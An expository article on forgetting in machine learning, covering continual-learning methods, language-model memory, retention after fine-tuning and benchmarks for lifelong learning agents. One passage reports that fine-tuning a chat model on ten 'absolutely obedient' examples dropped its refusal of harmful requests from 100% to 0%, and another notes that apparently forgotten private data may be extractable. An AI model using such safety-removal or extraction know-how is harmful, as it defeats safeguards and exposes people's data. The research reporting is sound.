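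| Bird species, from scratch, 10 tasks | 39.8% | 42.3% | 43.1% |
| ImageNet-100, 10 tasks | 44.8% | 73.8% | 75.5% |

Memory Aware Synapses scored 52.2% and 69.4% on the first two tests, both within half a point of EWC. On these tests, at least, the third term of the loss made more difference than the choice of importance measure.

Atari games are a harsher case, where starting from weights trained on earlier games lowered the reward on new games by 31% to 54% compared with starting from random weights. AFEC's reward on new games was 28% to 51% higher than EWC's.

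In the one-weight model from the first section, the third term does nothing that a weaker penalty on old tasks would not. Task A needs w = 1 and task B needs w = −1. EWC with λ = 1 stops at −0.6, and AFEC with λ = λₑ = 1 stops at −0.78, exactly where EWC stops with λ = 0.5. But that model has only one solution to B. A large network has many, and training a separate set of weights may reach a good one that the old weights would have steered it away from. Wang and colleagues also searched for the best settings for EWC, so AFEC's lead probably isn't just due to tuning.

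The name "active forgetting" slightly overstates what the method does, since AFEC lost about as much performance on old tasks as EWC did. Its gains came from learning new tasks better. These gains require training a second set of weights on every task, which roughly doubles the computation if both sets take equally long to train, and searching for a good λₑ. The method's only criterion for old knowledge is whether it helps with the current task, even if the old tasks will return.

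### Replacing units that have stopped being useful

A network may also fail to learn because its units have become useless, whether or not they helped with earlier tasks. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues studied this problem, called loss of plasticity, in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. In one test, a network learned thousands of tasks one after another, each requiring it to distinguish between photographs of two ImageNet classes. The tasks were about equally difficult, but accuracy on new ones fell from as much as 89% early on to about 77% by the 2,000th, roughly the accuracy of a linear model. Over long training, many units began to output zero for almost every input, the weights grew large, and the remaining units carried increasingly redundant information.

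Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small amount of replacement to ordinary training:

1. For every unit, the learner keeps a running average of its usefulness, which is the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. At each step, it picks a very small fraction of the least useful units. With 1,000 units in a layer and a rate of 1 in 10,000, it replaces one unit every ten steps.
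3. It gives each replacement random incoming weights and sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't disturb the network's predictions.
4. It protects new units from replacement for a while, since their usefulness also starts at zero.

The method kept the network learning over thousands of tasks. It adds little overhead, because the learner tracks only a usefulness score and an age for each unit. Like the full resets in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, it renews the network's ability to learn, but it preserves most of the network's knowledge. In 2025 Fernando Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues compared replacing whole units with replacing single weights. Replacing weights preserved plasticity better in small networks and in networks with layer normalisation, a common step that rescales each layer's activity. In larger networks without layer normalisation, the two worked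 equally well.

Continual backpropagation, however, remedies loss of plasticity and does not protect old skills. A unit that responds only to winter storms is inactive all summer, so its usefulness score falls until the learner replaces it. Because the score is based on recent data, it can't distinguish a worn-out unit from one that will be useful again next winter.

### Forgetting in language models and agents

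Some current language models contain a close relative of the Hopfield network. Their linear-attention layers read text with a memory of fixed size, a matrix S. For each token, the layer computes a key k, which acts as an address, and a value v, and adds their product to the matrix. As more pairs accumulate, they interfere, just as patterns do in a Hopfield network. Many designs therefore use

S ← αS + vkᵀ,

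where α is a forget gate between 0 and 1. Felix Gers and colleagues introduced such gates in 2000 for an earlier kind of network. The gate acts as a forgetting factor that the model computes afresh from each token. Training adjusts this computation to improve predictions, so the model can learn to hold on to a name throughout a scene and clear its memory when the subject changes.

Fading weakens everything in the matrix. Gated DeltaNet, from 2024, can also erase a particular entry by subtracting what the matrix holds under the new token's key before writing the new value. Suppose a text gives Germany's capital as Bonn and later corrects it to Berlin, with the same key and α = 0.9. The fading rule returns a mixture of 0.9 parts Bonn to 1 part Berlin, while full subtraction returns only Berlin. Both rules add only a little computation per token. They can fail on text unlike the training data,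 where the model may have erased a detail that seldom mattered in training but is essential now. It can't recover that detail without reading the text again.

These gates control what a model retains while it processes a text. To make lasting changes to what it retains, developers have to change its weights, and sparse memory finetuning, a method from 2025, limits which weights change. Jessy Lin and colleagues used a model that has a large table of memory slots and reads only a few of them for each token. When the model is trained on new facts, the method updates only the slots that it uses heavily for the new text and rarely for general text. They measured forgetting by the drop in the model's score on NaturalQuestions, a set of general knowledge questions. Training all the weights on new facts cut the score by 89%, and LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights, cut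 it by 71%. Updating only the chosen slots cut it by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

The method needs a count of how often general text uses each slot, which developers can prepare in advance. Its weak point is the choice of that text, because a slot that holds a rare medical warning may look almost unused and be among the first to change.

Agents built on language models often store their memories outside the model as separate notes, so they can use the kind of history that Anderson and Schooler studied. MemoryBank, a system from 2023 that gives chatbots a long-term memory, scores each memory by

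R = e^(−t/S),

where t is the time since the last recall. The strength S starts at 1 and rises by 1 with every recall. The designers took the idea from Ebbinghaus, but his data don't follow an exponential curve. If time is in days, a memory that the chatbot has recalled four times has S = 5. Its score falls to 14% after ten days and to about two in a billion after 100, so an allergy that a user mentions every few months would be almost certain to go. The rule is very cheap, but a power function would cost no more and would fit the evidence better. Neither would be safe for an allergy without a separate score for the harm that forgetting would cause.

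Grimaud, Longin and Herzig (2024), in *SNN-based online learning of concepts and action laws in an open world*, propose that an agent should lose whatever knowledge is least useful at the time and reuse the neurons that held it. They suggest details and old, unused memories as candidates, and say that defining "less useful" is a key problem. Their agent explores a simple grid world and learns concepts of places and of the effects of its actions. When a door opened to a second room, the agent used general rules from the first room to act sensibly there, and it learned new rules without catastrophically forgetting old ones. When some rules changed, it quickly updated them. General rules are worth keeping because they can apply in places the agent has never seen, and a record of each memory's past use would not capture that value. But two rooms are too few to test whether an agent would discard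 the right things over a long life.

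## When is forgetting still a defect?

Every rule for choosing what to forget assumes that the learner has to forget something. In most published experiments it didn't have to, because the same network could learn all the tasks when trained on them together. Forgetting in those cases is a defect of the training method rather than a result of limited capacity.

### What joint training proves

Joint training doesn't always succeed. *Forgetting in Language Models* cites estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters can store at most 3 megabytes. How much of that is free depends on earlier training. The model of this size that could not hold both its old text and new data had already been trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter. With self-generated replay, a small model pretrained on only 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without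 getting worse at English. Developers now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run, so forced forgetting may be more common in practice than in the classic demonstrations.

Successful joint training shows only that some setting of the weights works for all the tasks. The learner also has to find that setting. Joint training gives the learner all the data at once, and repeating that after every task takes a lot of computation.

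Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, measured how much of this advantage comes simply from seeing the data in a better order. They recorded the successful solutions that language models produced during reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems. They then trained fresh copies of the original models to imitate those solutions, either in the order in which they had appeared or shuffled. Both versions made one pass through the same data. In a third version, the model saw the solutions in order but also replayed earlier ones, which doubled the training examples per step. The table shows how far the final success rate fell below the best rate reached on each problem, averaged over problems:

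| Problems and model | In order | Shuffled | In order, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 points | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 7.9 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Mathematics, Llama3.2-3B | 7.3 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-3B | 4.7 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Programming, Llama3.2-3B | 12.4 | 4.3 | 10.4 |
| Programming, Qwen3-1.7B | 7.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |

Shuffling reduced forgetting every time, but a real learner can't shuffle its data, because that would require solutions it hasn't found yet. It can use replay, but replay helped less than shuffling in five of the six cases. So some forgetting that joint training would prevent is hard to avoid when data arrives in sequence.

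This reply works for learners that are short of data or computation, but it doesn't justify forgetting that a little replay would prevent. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model learned a standard sequence of language tasks and lost an average of 13.93 points on the earlier ones. Replaying the model's own answers to old questions cut the loss to 0.65 points with a replay budget of 10%, and to 2.29 points with a budget of 1%. Few developers lack the computation for a 1% budget.

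### When the knowledge is still there

A low score on an old task may not mean the knowledge is gone. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, started with a chat model that scored 100% on a test of refusing harmful requests. Training on ten examples that recast the model as an absolutely obedient agent cut its score to 0%. Training on ten refusals then raised it to about 99%. Developers typically use more than 100,000 examples for safety training, so it is very unlikely that ten examples erased what the model had learned and another ten rebuilt it.

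To test the idea under control, Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people with birthdays, universities, employers and so on.

1. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 of the people, then trained it to answer questions about them.
2. They trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.
3. At various points they took a copy of the model, retrained it briefly on questions about half of the old people, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was still nearly 100% after those 150 steps and 96% at the end of training.

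The model couldn't have learned the second half's birthdays from the first half's, so the facts must have survived in the weights. They call this spurious forgetting, where the model loses the ability to apply what it knows to the task. But recovering that ability required old data. Without it, their best remedy was to freeze the network's bottom layers, which raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, still far below 96%.

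Sometimes a model recovers forgotten facts without being trained on them again. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a small model on two groups of invented people, with each group's home towns, employers and other details drawn from a separate list. They then trained it only on new people with details from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered as this training continued, and then slowly declined without recovering again.

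According to Palit and colleagues, questions about home towns all look alike to the model, so the first updates push its answers to all of them towards the second list. Suppose that for one old person the model gives Boston a score of 5, Chicago 3 and Lyon 1, and only Lyon is on the second list. If the push adds 6 to every town on that list, Lyon wins with 7. Boston is still ahead of Chicago, so removing the push would restore the right answer. Training removes most of it once the model has learned the new people individually, because by then the push obscures the details that tell them apart. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts accumulate and cause the lasting decline. When they subtracted the shared push from the model's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline was left.

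The same pattern appeared in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, but the old facts recovered on their own only when the new facts were arbitrary. When the model learned the manufacturers of real products, the kind of product helped predict the manufacturer, so the push stayed useful and the old facts stayed hidden. Removing the strongest direction of change from each weight matrix brought most of them back. These results come from one model and one kind of knowledge, and skills may behave differently.

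In one respect, these experiments weaken the case for allowing forgetting, which rests on freeing memory for something better. Hidden facts still occupy the weights, so a learner that forgets in this way loses the use of them without gaining any room.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The choice of training method also affects how much a model forgets. Developers mostly adapt language models in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

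In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to train a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They ran both methods with dozens of settings to compare models that were equally good at the new task. Reinforcement learning left performance on older tasks nearly unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning consistently lowered it.

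Forgetting could be predicted from how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. In a small test with handwritten digits, this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for various measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, it explained 71%.

The digit test also shows why reinforcement learning stays close to the original model. The network had to classify digits as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, it assigns a probability of 60% to 4, 30% to 8 and 10% to 9. Reinforcement learning reduces the probability of 9 and leaves 4 and 8 in roughly their old proportions, at 67% and 33%. Supervised fine-tuning with every even digit labelled 2 would instead move the network towards an answer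 that is equally correct but was previously unlikely. When Shenfeld and colleagues used the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers for supervised fine-tuning, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin et al., 2026) proves a related result for a simple classifier that starts with no errors. If a teacher always gives the right answer but prefers some wordings to others ("four" to "4", say), the classifier learns that preference, which can make it answer old inputs wrongly. Under the same idealised conditions, reinforcement learning keeps the error at zero. The old solution remained available, so this forgetting is entirely avoidable.

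Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and traced it to training on the model's own current answers. Supervised fine-tuning on answers the model had generated before training still caused a lot of forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially.

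They also ran a simulation that bears on capacity. It represents the old knowledge and the new task as two bumps on a line, and the model as one or two bumps that can move. A model with one bump can't cover both. By the time it had learned the new task, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old bump under supervised fine-tuning and 0.70 under reinforcement learning, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with two bumps lost 0.12 under supervised fine-tuning and very little under reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore reduced forgetting only when the model had enough capacity to cover both the old knowledge and the new task.

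Reinforcement learning has drawbacks too. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a 3-billion-parameter model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly, and that Kullback–Leibler divergence alone did not fully predict forgetting. Shen and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning also forget during long runs. As the model improves, different problems provide a training signal, so the effective data keep changing even though the set of problems is fixed.

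### Does old knowledge help with new tasks?

If old knowledge makes new tasks easier to learn, forgetting harms a learner's performance on old tasks and also makes new ones harder to learn. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this on six image benchmarks in *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?* After each task, they froze the network's features and trained a temporary classifier on top, using a few examples of each class in the next task. They used this classifier's accuracy to measure forward transfer, which is how much old learning helps new learning.

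Methods that forgot less usually transferred better. The rank correlation between retention and transfer was mostly above 0.5, though it varied from 0.16 to 0.92. Networks that forgot less also tended to have more varied features that separated the next task's classes more cleanly.

Some of this correlation may come from access to data. The two methods that generally forgot least trained on all the data from earlier tasks, which a learner with limited resources couldn't do. On the two benchmarks made of photographs from successive years, networks that started from random weights became more accurate on earlier years, on average, as they learned later ones, so those correlations provide little evidence about forgetting. The measure also deliberately leaves out how much protecting old skills hinders learning the new task. This effect can be large. The Atari agents reached only about half the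 normal score on a new game when they used EWC. Chen and colleagues accept that a trade-off is unavoidable when the network is too small to store everything it is meant to.

One exception in their results was a method that started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained a new output layer before adjusting the rest. It transferred better than the two methods with full access to old data, even though it forgot more of the recent tasks. It had kept more of its original ImageNet ability, and those broad early features seem to have helped transfer more than what the network learned from the narrower tasks that followed.

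So the objection is right that the earlier rule for keeping a skill undervalues general knowledge. If T is the reward that a skill adds by making other tasks easier to learn, the agent should keep it when

p × R + T > V.

In the earlier example, the expected loss from forgetting was 0.5 and the memory was worth 1, so the agent should forget the skill. If the skill also saves 2 units on new tasks, the expected loss from forgetting rises to 2.5 and the agent should keep it.

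### Rare emergencies and small groups

Average reward can also rise despite forgetting that most people would call unacceptable. Suppose a diagnostic system forgets a disease that affects 1 patient in 10,000. Its accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, and a slight improvement on common illnesses may more than make up for this.

Small groups of people can lose out in the same way even if they use the system every day. If 1% of a speech recogniser's users speak a minority dialect and accuracy for them falls from 90% to 50%, the overall average drops by 0.4 points. If the freed capacity raises accuracy for everyone else by half a point, that adds about 0.5 points to the average, so the change counts as an improvement.

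The natural reply is that the reward was wrong. Kumar and colleagues' objective doesn't require every error to count equally, so a missed cancer can be penalized 10,000 times as heavily as a missed cold. This answers most of the objection, but two problems remain. First, extra weight for the dialect speakers only increases the penalty for failing them, and a large enough gain for the majority can still outweigh it. A minimum accuracy for each group would prevent that trade-off. Second, no finite stretch of time affects the objective, so a single disaster of any finite size doesn't either. Preventing one requires a separate constraint.

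Shen and colleagues' experiments also had losses that the averages didn't show. A model that solves a hard problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If its success rate drops to 0.1%, that chance falls to 6%, although the average success rate has fallen by only 4.9 percentage points. The loss may also be permanent, because reinforcement learning can't reward a correct answer that the model no longer produces. For a skill like this, the effort of relearning in the keep-or-forget rule is effectively unlimited.

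### What if nobody knows what will return?

The rule also depends on a probability that designers seldom know. Shenfeld and colleagues describe the set of a large model's earlier tasks as vast or even unbounded, so nobody can list them or estimate how often each will come up. Developers who release a model for others to adapt often don't know what it will be used for.

A developer who doesn't know which old tasks will matter has good reason to avoid forgetting when doing so takes little effort. If several solutions work equally well, a sensible default is to choose the one that changes the model's answers least. The developer can measure this change on the new task alone, without a list of old tasks. The change is an imperfect predictor of forgetting, and in the language models it left 29% of the variation unexplained.

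When memory is full, not knowing what will be needed later is no reason to favour old knowledge over new. A learner that refuses new knowledge to protect everything it already has is also betting on what it will need. The designer can make mistakes easier to reverse by keeping old copies of the model. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so storing a copy costs about 28 cents a month at the price Prabhu and colleagues used. The working model can then forget a skill without the developer losing it for good. This helps only if somebody notices that the skill is missing before it is urgently needed, which may not happen with a robot far from its engineers.

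### Forgetting is not deletion

Privacy law is one reason learners lose access to old data, and forgetting may seem like a benefit here. If the hospital's model can no longer answer questions about old patients, perhaps the hospital has met its duty to delete their records.

A model that appears to have forgotten information may still hold it. In Zheng and colleagues' recovery test, training on questions about half of the people learned earlier restored correct answers about the other half. An attacker who held some of the records might be able to extract the rest with almost the same procedure. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) likewise reports that information can appear forgotten on standard tests and still be recoverable.

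Retention and deletion therefore need different standards of proof. A skill is lost to its user if the model can't apply it when needed, even if the information survives. Private data are gone only if nobody can extract them, including a determined attacker with access to the weights. The same 96% that helps a developer recover a skill is a problem for a patient who asked for their data to be erased. The argument from limited memory doesn't depend on forgetting also protecting privacy, and its supporters would do better not to claim that benefit.

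### Can a formal definition identify harmful forgetting?

The test in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, in which a learner trains on its own predictions, also yields a general measure of forgetting. Sanati and colleagues start from everything the learner currently predicts about the future, which they write as q. After k steps of such training, they average the learner's new predictions over all the ways its self-generated labels could turn out. If the result is q*, the learner's propensity to forget is

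Γ = D(q ‖ q*),

where D measures the distance between the two distributions.

For example, suppose a Bayesian learner starts from a uniform prior, sees five heads and three tails, and gives heads a 60% chance. If it then samples a flip from its own predictions, its estimate rises to 7/11 after heads or falls to 6/11 after tails. The average is 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6, so it has forgotten nothing. Another learner assumes that the coin never changes but gives a 90% chance to whichever side it saw last. If it has just seen heads and samples a flip the same way, its average prediction for heads falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. It has forgotten, because each flip overwrites what it knew.

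Sanati and colleagues estimate Γ by making many copies of a network, training each on its own predictions, and comparing the average of the copies with the original. Their definition separates forgetting from justified changes in predictions and from cases where new data improve performance on old tasks. The forgetting measure of Chaudhry and colleagues can't make either distinction because it uses only accuracy.

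It doesn't separate harmful forgetting from harmless forgetting, as Sanati and colleagues' thought experiments show. A memory with room for five bits forgets when it drops an old bit to store a new one, whether or not anyone will ever ask for the old bit. A learner that never updates gets a perfect score because it has nothing to forget. If somebody swaps a trained classifier's output labels, it also gets a perfect score, even though all its answers are now wrong.

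Their experiments also suggest that some forgetting can be useful. When they varied the momentum of gradient descent (how strongly past updates carry over into the next one), a small network learned fastest at a setting with moderate forgetting. They conclude that the best amount of forgetting in deep learning is rarely zero. But momentum affects learning in other ways too, so the forgetting may not have caused the faster learning.

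Sanati and colleagues deliberately define forgetting as a property of the learner alone. How much harm forgetting does also depends on what the learner will later need to know and how serious each mistake is. Kumar and colleagues' forgetting term accounts for what the learner will need, because it counts only information that would have improved a later prediction, but calculating it requires knowing how the environment generates its data. The designer has to specify how serious each mistake is.

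## What should a lifelong learning agent be tested on?

Most researchers list requirements for a continual learner. They broadly agree that it should learn new tasks quickly without using too many resources, but they differ on how much it has to remember. A learner that forgets on purpose can rank first or last depending on how a test treats old tasks.

### Lists of requirements, or a single objective?

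Schwarz and colleagues argue for graceful forgetting, but the same paper also gives five requirements for a good method. It should:

- still perform reasonably well on old tasks
- use old knowledge to learn new tasks faster or better
- get better at old tasks when it learns a related new one
- cope with a large number of tasks
- work without task labels, and ideally without clear boundaries between tasks

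In a network of fixed size, learning many tasks eventually conflicts with performing well on the old ones, and the list gives no way to decide how much performance on the old tasks should decline.

*Benchmarking Continual Learning from Cognitive Perspectives* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) bases its requirements on human memory. It requires a learner to learn new tasks and retain old ones however long the sequence, to be sensitive to similarities and differences between tasks, and to use memory and training time efficiently. None of the tested methods met all three requirements. Most failed on long sequences, and none could identify the various relationships between tasks.

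Liu and colleagues measure adaptability by combining average accuracy with backward transfer, because a learner that has learned little can still get a good forgetting score. Both measures fall when a learner loses an old skill, whether or not the skill still matters. Liu and colleagues describe the brain as choosing which short-term memories to store for the long term, but a learner scores no higher on their measures for choosing well what to keep.

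Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning*, start from practical problems instead. They examined 77 continual learning papers from four major conferences in 2022 and 2023. All but three papers limited how many examples the learner could store, and most stored none at all. Only three compared methods under the same limit on computation, two others tried to minimise it, and more than half never mentioned it. Yet computation matters in all five of the applications that Verwimp and colleagues describe, often more than memory does:

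| Application | Main limits | Aim | Old knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a model's mistakes | Memory, only if old data are inaccessible | Good performance with little computation | Everything the correction doesn't concern |
| Adapting a model to a person or specialism | Memory, if training happens on a personal device | Good specialised performance with less computation than retraining | Whatever is still relevant |
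| Learning on a small device | Memory and computation | The best performance within those limits | Initial abilities, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's collision avoidance |
| Updating a model with new data | Performance must match retraining from scratch | Less computation | Whatever a retrained model would know |
| Reinforcement learning | Few limits on storage | Faster training | Skills that help with other tasks |

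Correcting a model requires some forgetting. When a country's leader changes, the model should stop giving the old name, and privacy law may require a developer to remove a person's face from the model. A test that kept the old answers would count both changes as failures.

Judging learners by Kumar and colleagues' average reward, instead of by a list of requirements, would settle conflicts between the requirements. But an engineer can't tell from a single number what to fix, because a low score could come from lost knowledge, slow learning or outdated beliefs. A high average reward also doesn't guarantee that a model deletes what the law requires it to delete. A sensible compromise is to rank learners by average reward, treat legal and safety requirements as fixed limits, and use measures of forgetting, transfer and resource use to explain the ranking.

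### Should every past task count?

Verwimp and colleagues describe a case in which the choice of test data determines whether an update was an improvement. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a language model on news from 1969 to 2017, then updated it on newer articles. The update reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 10% on news from 2018 and 2019, but increased it by 5% on earlier years. The update therefore made the model worse if all years count equally, but better if more than about a third of the text it will process comes from 2018 and 2019.

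Weighting by use can also favour old knowledge. In another example, Dingliwal and colleagues taught a speech recogniser specialist words. It became much better at those words and slightly worse at others. The specialist words made up less than 1% of all the words. If accuracy rose by 30 points on 1% of words, a drop of about 0.3 points on the rest would cancel the gain.

In the made-up example below, two learners have trained on tasks A, B, C and D in turn. The Keeper protects all its old skills, which makes it slower to learn. The Forgetter protects only A, which it predicts will return often.

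| Score | Share of future examples | Keeper | Forgetter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy on A | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Final accuracy on B | 5% | 80% | 30% |
| Final accuracy on C | 5% | 80% | 30% |
| Final accuracy on D | 30% | 80% | 90% |
| Average, all tasks equal | – | **80%** | 60% |
| Online accuracy during training | – | 75% | **85%** |
| Average, weighted by share of future examples | – | 80% | **84%** |

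The Keeper wins by 20 points if every task counts equally, but the Forgetter wins on the other two scores. Losing B and C doesn't reduce the Forgetter's online accuracy, because neither task came back during training. It does reduce the weighted average, and the Keeper would win on that score if B and C together were forecast to make up more than a sixth of future examples.

The weighted average also leaves out relearning. Suppose B returns for 1,000 examples, and the Forgetter stays at 30% for the first 100 before recovering to 90%. Its accuracy over all 1,000 is 84%, which is higher than the Keeper's 80%. A long test stream in which tasks return as often as they would in practice would measure both the loss and the recovery.

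Online codelength, a score described in *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024), could measure the cost of relearning directly. For N examples with |Y| possible labels, it is

log₂|Y| − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, model trained on the first i − 1 examples),

where the sum runs from the second example to the last. A correct label to which the model gave a probability of 50% adds 1 bit, and one to which it gave 95% adds only 0.07. A learner that recovers a forgotten task after a few examples therefore gets a much shorter codelength than one that has to start again.

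Some newer tests still count all forgetting as a loss. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025) gives coding agents a sequence of software problems. It defines plasticity, P, as the average success rate on each task immediately after the agent processes it, and stability, S, as 1 minus average forgetting. The overall score is their harmonic mean, 2PS / (P + S). An agent with P = 0.9 and S = 0.5 scores 0.64, while an agent with P = 0.6 that forgets nothing scores 0.75. Evaluators can give plasticity more weight. With the usual weighted formula and a parameter of 0.5, the first agent scores 0.78 and the second 0.65. But whatever the weight, forgetting an abandoned codebase lowers the score as much as forgetting the same amount about a codebase in daily use.

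### What happens when the data don't wait?

Online accuracy counts old tasks only when they return, but the usual way of measuring it favours slow methods. The experimenter pauses the stream while the learner trains, so extra computation doesn't lower the score. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that checks tweets for misinformation. If 350,000 tweets arrive every minute and the system takes ten minutes to train on one minute's worth, about 3.1 million more tweets will arrive before it finishes.

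In the real-time test, the stream never pauses, and its speed is set so that simple replay can just keep up. A method that needs k times as much computation finishes one update every k steps. It skips the data that arrive in between, and predictions during that time come from an older version of the model. Riemannian Walk, a penalty method from Chaudhry and colleagues, needs twice as much computation as simple replay, so it trains on half the data. PoLRS, which trains three copies of the model at different learning rates, trains on a third of the data, and GSS, which selects examples to store, trains on about a sixth.

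Ghunaim and colleagues tested these methods on a stream of 39 million time-stamped photographs. The model had to identify which of 712 locations each photograph came from. Simple replay beat every other method, including recent state-of-the-art ones. Falling behind the stream can't be the only reason the others lost, because ACE takes no more computation than simple replay. Simple replay also won when they slowed the stream to suit the method that needed the most computation and used the extra time to replay more old examples.

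A learner that forgets on purpose would do well on this test if forgetting saved computation and the lost skills were rarely needed again. A method that doubles its computation to protect old skills misses half of the new data. The winning method stores and replays recently seen images, so it already favours recent knowledge.

Online accuracy can also overstate the ability of learners that remember only the last few examples. If a tourist uploads ten photographs of Paris in a row, a model can get nine of them right just by repeating the previous label. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) proposes near-future accuracy, which tests the model on a slightly later example. After training on example t, the model predicts the label of example t + 1 + S, where S is the smallest gap at which labels no longer correlate with the labels it has just trained on. With S = 0, this is ordinary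 online accuracy.

Near-future accuracy changed the ranking of methods. OverAdapt, which adapts strongly to recent data, did worse than a simpler baseline once the correlation was gone, and training only the network's last layer no longer consistently helped. Near-future accuracy also matched how much information each method retained more closely than online accuracy did. Some of the apparent benefit of forgetting therefore came from repeated labels.

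But repeated labels can be worth exploiting, as they were for Koop's agent in the black and white world. Tracking would have no advantage in that world if S were large enough to remove the correlation between successive colours. Online accuracy is a realistic test if the correct label arrives before the next prediction. If labels arrive days later, a system can't use them to predict the next photograph, so near-future accuracy is a better guide.

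### How do researchers test language agents?

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, test whether the notes and conversation histories that language agents keep help them with later problems. They built six streams, each with a hidden structure that an agent can discover only through experience, and had experts check the designs. What an agent can safely forget differs from stream to stream:

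- **Database questions.** The agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. After question 20, a migration changes some of the tables and columns, so the agent should discard what it knew about them.
- **Software bugs.** The agent fixes nine bugs in one codebase and then ten in another. It loses nothing by forgetting the details of the first codebase after the switch.
- **Poker.** The agent plays 120 hands against three opponents with fixed strategies. Two of them return later, so forgetting how they play can be expensive.
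- **Radio signals.** The agent maps transmitters from 90 scans. Transmitters can fall silent for long periods, but they still count towards the score, so forgetting a silent one lowers it.
- **Patient survival.** The agent combines evidence from five studies of a fictional disease. Each study measures different variables, so the agent needs what it learned from earlier ones.
- **Furniture sales.** The agent makes forecasts in 12 successive years but receives only one store's sales from the past year each time. It can use older sales records only if it kept them.

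The main measure of learning is gain, which compares the same agent with and without memory:

gain = (average reward with memory − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without).

In the database stream, a correct answer earns 1 minus the fraction of the 15 allowed exploratory queries that the agent used, and a wrong answer earns 0. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code averaged 0.551 with memory and 0.205 without. Memory therefore raised its average reward by 0.346 out of a possible 0.795, or about 44% of the possible improvement.

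Asawa and colleagues also divide gain into stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain from the first problem of each new phase of a stream, when the agent has only earlier experience to go on. Plasticity is the gain from all the other problems. This definition of stability is narrow. When a poker opponent returns for ten hands, only the first counts towards stability, and the other nine count towards plasticity even if the agent wins them because it remembers the opponent.

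The table averages results over all six streams. It gives reward relative to GPT-5.4 without memory, on a scale where 100% is the maximum.

| Type of memory and model | Reward | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.4 |
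| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.3 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.8 |

Even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement, though all the models date from April 2026 or earlier and newer ones may do better. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, this holds for the notepad and for ACE, which keeps an evolving playbook of lessons. But Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the most relevant ones, matched the full history on gain. The top system's lead is also small, and it is tied with Claude Code at 24.1% on the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*.

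The success of full history doesn't show that agents should never forget. The streams have only 12 to 120 problems each, so agents could keep most or all of their history and seldom had to choose what to drop. In poker, five of the 12 systems did worse with memory than without it, though only two by a wide margin. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 115 big blinds (the larger of poker's two forced bets) with a notepad, compared with 317 without memory. An agent that wiped its notes after every hand would have scored the same as it did without memory, so its gain from memory would have been zero, which is better than the losses of all five.

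Some agents had the right information but used it badly. One agent predicted flat sales of about 230 a year for a bed frame, then, after its next score, switched to predicting growth of about 16% a year. Another had seen relevant evidence in earlier studies of the fictional disease but gave 28 of the 36 patient groups identical survival estimates. In Kumar and colleagues' terms, this is inferential error, which a larger memory wouldn't fix.

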